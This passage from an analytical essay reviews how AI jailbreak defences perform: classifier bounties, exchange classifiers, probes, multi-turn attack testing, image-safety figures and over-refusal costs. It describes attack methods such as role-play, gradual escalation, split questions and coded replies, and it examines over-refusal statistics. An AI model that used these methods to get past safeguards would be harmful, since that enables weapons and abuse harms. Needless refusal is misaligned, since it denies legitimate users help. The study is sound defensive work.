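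Here z is the raw score after each token, and σ converts it to a probability. The estimate can't fall, because once the filter has stopped a reply, the user never sees the rest. Stopping a reply partway limits how much of a harmful answer gets out, but one mistakenly high score can cut off a harmless one.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and estimates that 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions about weapons. The participants tried role-play, gradual escalation, encodings and questions split into parts, so the test covered most of the chat families. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

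The paper's "over 3,000 hours" of attacks is the low end of an estimate. The central figure is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on participants' own reports, which may be too high.

The most successful participants reworded questions until they looked harmless, or elicited very long answers that earned points from the automated grader. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these people mostly exploited the grading rather than the filters. That is convincing for the long answers, but rewording a question to look harmless is lexical camouflage, and if the answer still contained what the attacker wanted, the filters had missed it.

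The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it useless as a product. The team then built a version that was cheaper to run and had fewer false alarms, and tested it with automated attacks on chemical-weapons questions. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against refusal training alone, and under 5% of the time once the filters were added. The filters raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

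The thousands of hours of human attacks and the low refusal rate come from different systems. The later version also covered a narrower subject. When the researchers applied the improved method to the original, broader list of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

### Checking a reply together with its request

Two kinds of attack got past the first generation. In one, the user scattered parts of a question through a longer harmless text and had the model put them together. In the other, lexical camouflage was applied to the reply: the model answered in coded language, which the output filter did not flag.

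These attacks also made the answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined scattered questions with disguised answers. Cunningham and colleagues still treated the weakness as serious because someone might find a version that reduces accuracy less.

They solved this with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply in the context of the conversation. They then reduced the computation the system needs in two steps. Paid attackers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about weapons. The table shows how many jailbreaks got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

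| System | Attempts | Jailbreaks found | Added computing, relative to the first generation | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The paper compares jailbreaks per attempt, and by that measure the final version is nearly four times as robust as the first generation. But the final version had one jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, where the first generation's rate would have produced only about four, so the difference could be luck. The three newer systems together had eight jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, which makes a real improvement more likely but doesn't prove it.

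The evidence on cost is much firmer. The final version begins with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the chat model's own internal activity that adds almost nothing to the cost. The probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. For these, the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

A false alarm from the probe leads only to a second check, so the probe can be sensitive without causing many refusals. The team also trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so a single odd word is less likely to trigger it.

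Over-refusal fell less than the paper's headline comparison suggests. The paper compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but in its own tests the first generation refused only 0.073% of requests. The exchange classifier alone refused fewer requests than the final version.

In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found a jailbreak that got the final version to answer all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage version either, but expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. Even if paid volunteers find no universal jailbreak, better-equipped attackers may therefore still find one.

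### Whole conversations and linked accounts

An exchange classifier can in principle catch gradual escalation because it receives the earlier turns. But the published results aren't broken down by jailbreak family, so they don't show how much of the classifier's advantage comes from conversations that escalate.

Developers also test how well the chat model itself resists this kind of attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated attackers that read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. The model withstands a request only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, so the share of requests it withstands is 1 − ASR-n. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those used in its training. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that protect the public product.

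In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, Claude Sonnet 5 did about as well as Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic says the newer model tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in the conversation. Doing so could stop an escalation before the harmful part and give an honest user a chance to explain. But a dishonest user could respond with a made-up identity, which the model would then have to detect.

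A list of jailbreak families may also help a model detect attacks, as it helped GPT-5 in the October 2025 test by Giarrusso and colleagues. The gain was largest, at 29.4%, for attempts to make the model state falsehoods, and minimal for requests for information that could cause non-physical harm. Perhaps the list helps most when the subject doesn't look dangerous. GPT-5 missed 18 of the 91 attacks both with and without the list.

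The test didn't measure false alarms, which Giarrusso and colleagues consider a less severe risk because they only block harmless prompts. That view may be reasonable for a detector that triggers a second check, but it is hard to accept for one that ends conversations, since nearly all users are innocent and even a low rate of false alarms would affect many of them.

OpenAI says it made Astra's safeguards better at using context from several conversations. It also trained the model to refuse more strictly for accounts that it considers higher risk. These changes could help when someone splits a goal across separate chats or retries in new ones, provided they keep using the same account.

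A mistake at this level affects more than one answer. The stricter boundary covers more subjects with both legitimate and harmful uses, so a security researcher whom the system wrongly flags may lose help with much of their work.

### Judging the answer instead of the topic

A chat model that decides whether to answer based on the topic has to guess whether someone asking about scams is a novelist or a con artist. Deciding based on what the answer would contain can avoid part of this problem. The model could explain in general terms how a scammer wins trust, which would help the novelist write the scene, and leave out a ready-made script.

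OpenAI's main safety metric now follows this approach. The safe completion rate in the Astra system card is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions are within policy, whether or not it refused. OpenAI says Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on harmful requests and more helpful on legitimate ones, with fewer judgemental caveats.

This approach should work best against fictional impersonation, because a dangerous answer stays dangerous whoever asks for it. It should also work against disguised wording if the model understands the request. It helps less with divided goals, where every answer can be safe by itself. It also helps little when the text itself is the harm, as with a fake abstract, because there is no dangerous detail to leave out.

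OpenAI still counts refusals in tests where any real help would be harmful. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The older model may be at a disadvantage. OpenAI built the fixed prompt sets in Astra's system card using attacking models instructed to jailbreak GPT models, and it says it expects earlier models to score lower. If the cyber figures come from such a set, they overstate the general improvement.

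To avoid testing Astra only on familiar attacks, OpenAI used an attacking model that had contributed nothing to Astra's training to write half the prompts in each fixed set.

### How well current models hold up

The layers can fail independently, as an outside test by SecureBio showed in late 2026 with several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that had different safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An early version without the separate biological classifiers rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening, although GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests under similar conditions. Versions with the full production safeguards refused them every time.

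SecureBio reported the problem to OpenAI, which supplied an updated model that refused all the requests even without the classifiers. The public would probably not have noticed the original problem, because the classifiers compensated for the model's failure to refuse. But anyone who bypassed the classifiers would have found that the model refused very little.

Anthropic reports similarly strong safeguards, with some weak points. In release tests of Claude Fable 5, it found that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". For Fable 5.1, it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, the kind it considers most serious. But Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. This fits Franco's finding that persuasive pretexts worked better on Fable 5.1 than on its predecessor.

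The definition of a jailbreak is also in dispute. The well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator said that a method using several AI agents had extracted useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives from Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful help.

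Anthropic has published a list of cyber harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and aren't meant to prevent, and a draft scale for jailbreak severity, which it developed with partner organisations. A reply can break the model's rules and still fall outside the harms these classifiers are meant to prevent. It would still count as a successful jailbreak under the broader definition used for most of the experiments on the five families.

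Resistance also varies widely between companies, as FAR.AI's cost estimates showed, so claims about "current models" should specify the model, the subject and the safeguards that were running.

### Weapons, sex and violence

Most of the strongest evidence concerns weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic trained and tested its published Constitutional Classifiers on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the low jailbreak success rates don't directly measure how well the classifiers would block erotic stories or violent pictures.

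There is a good reason for concentrating on universal jailbreaks in these subjects. Sharma and colleagues give an illustrative model in which making a weapon takes a series of steps, and the attacker needs help with each. Suppose a jailbreak has a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer at any step, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten is

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006,$$

or about 0.6%. Real steps vary in difficulty, a partial answer may be enough for some, and an attacker can try again, so this is far from a risk estimate. It does show why filters with some gaps can still obstruct a long project.

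A filter that stops 95% of attempts would greatly hinder someone who needs ten separate answers, but someone who wants a sexual picture of a classmate needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of succeeding, that would take about 20 attempts on average.

OpenAI's image safeguards don't fit a simple division between well-protected and neglected subjects. The system card for Images 2.5 allows a rough comparison of how well the checks work by subject. If B is the share of test prompts that the checks blocked and S the share that led to a forbidden picture the user would have seen, then

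$$c = \frac{B}{B+S}$$

is the share of these outcomes that the checks stopped. The table covers one of the two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst.

| Subject | Forbidden picture shown (S) | Share stopped (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.52% | 99.4% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 96.2% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 95.2% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 93.8% |
| Help with wrongdoing | 2.86% | 78.1% |

Sexual content has the strictest protection here. The last column may overstate how well the checks work, because some blocked prompts might have produced acceptable pictures. The rates for violence also depend on the image model. With the other model, Flare, 1.93% of violence prompts led to a forbidden picture, the same as with Images 2.0, though OpenAI found none of these changes statistically significant.

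OpenAI uses a separate procedure for biological risks. Its tests indicated that neither image model reached its threshold for high risk, but it applied the safeguards for that level anyway. The image monitor applies a separate biological policy, other models and human reviewers look for misuse afterwards, and OpenAI suspends some accounts when it finds a continuing pattern. The card gives less detail on the broader monitoring for all subjects and the several sets of tests for risks to minors.

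These figures come from a fixed test set, and a new combination of harmless-looking words can still get through. Mindgard's researchers used one in 2026 to evade the fix for the ChatGPT request they had reported.

### Who bears the cost of false alarms

Every family of jailbreak resembles some legitimate requests. Novelists ask how a murderer would hide evidence, and doctors ask about fatal doses. Patients may use euphemisms for sex or drugs out of embarrassment, poets write in metaphor, and artists ask for nudes. People in distress may mention a loss and then ask a question whose danger depends on that loss. A safeguard that reacts to the form of a jailbreak will hinder these people first.

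A safeguard can have a low overall refusal rate and still refuse many harmless chemistry and biology questions. Anthropic's final classifiers refused 0.05% of traffic, but most conversations have nothing to do with weapons science. If 1% of traffic concerned chemistry and biology and all the refusals fell there, 5% of that traffic would be refused. The real share isn't public, but the evidence suggests that refusals are concentrated in these subjects. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

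Anthropic tried to make false alarms less disruptive in Claude Fable 5 by sending requests flagged by the filters to the less capable Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such switch. Up to 5% of sessions therefore had at least one, which is far more than 0.05%, although a session can contain many requests and a switch is milder than a refusal. Interconnects says the filters appear quite sensitive and can frustrate users.

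OpenAI's system card gives no general figure for over-refusal of picture requests. This is a significant omission because people create 4 billion pictures a week with ChatGPT, Codex and the API, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If the checks wrongly blocked one harmless request for every 2,000 pictures created, they would block 2 million harmless requests a week. Illustrators and medical teachers would probably be affected disproportionately, because many of their subjects look like forbidden ones.

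Stricter training can also make models refuse harmless requests, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion found with past-tense jailbreaks. Newer models seem to balance strictness and helpfulness better. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and says Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

But a low refusal rate doesn't guarantee good answers to people in distress. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. Other companies that build on the same models write their own system prompts, so their users may not benefit.

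OpenAI's tests include conversations in which no single message reveals that someone may harm themselves or others. The model is supposed to recognise the danger and calm the situation. OpenAI reports significant gains for Astra, both with and without safety information from earlier conversations. Looking beyond single messages serves the user as well as the public in these cases, so it doesn't always sacrifice helpfulness for safety.

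### Rules about the result

Some legal rules apply whatever form the prompt takes. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear naked, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban comes from an amendment that took effect on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

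A ban on the app covers cases that jailbreak defences can't, such as the tools on Hugging Face that undressed a person when AI Forensics asked without using a jailbreak.

General image generators are a harder case because they refuse plain requests to undress someone but may comply with disguised ones. Regulators will have to decide how much protection is enough. The person in the picture suffers the same harm whether the request was plain or disguised.
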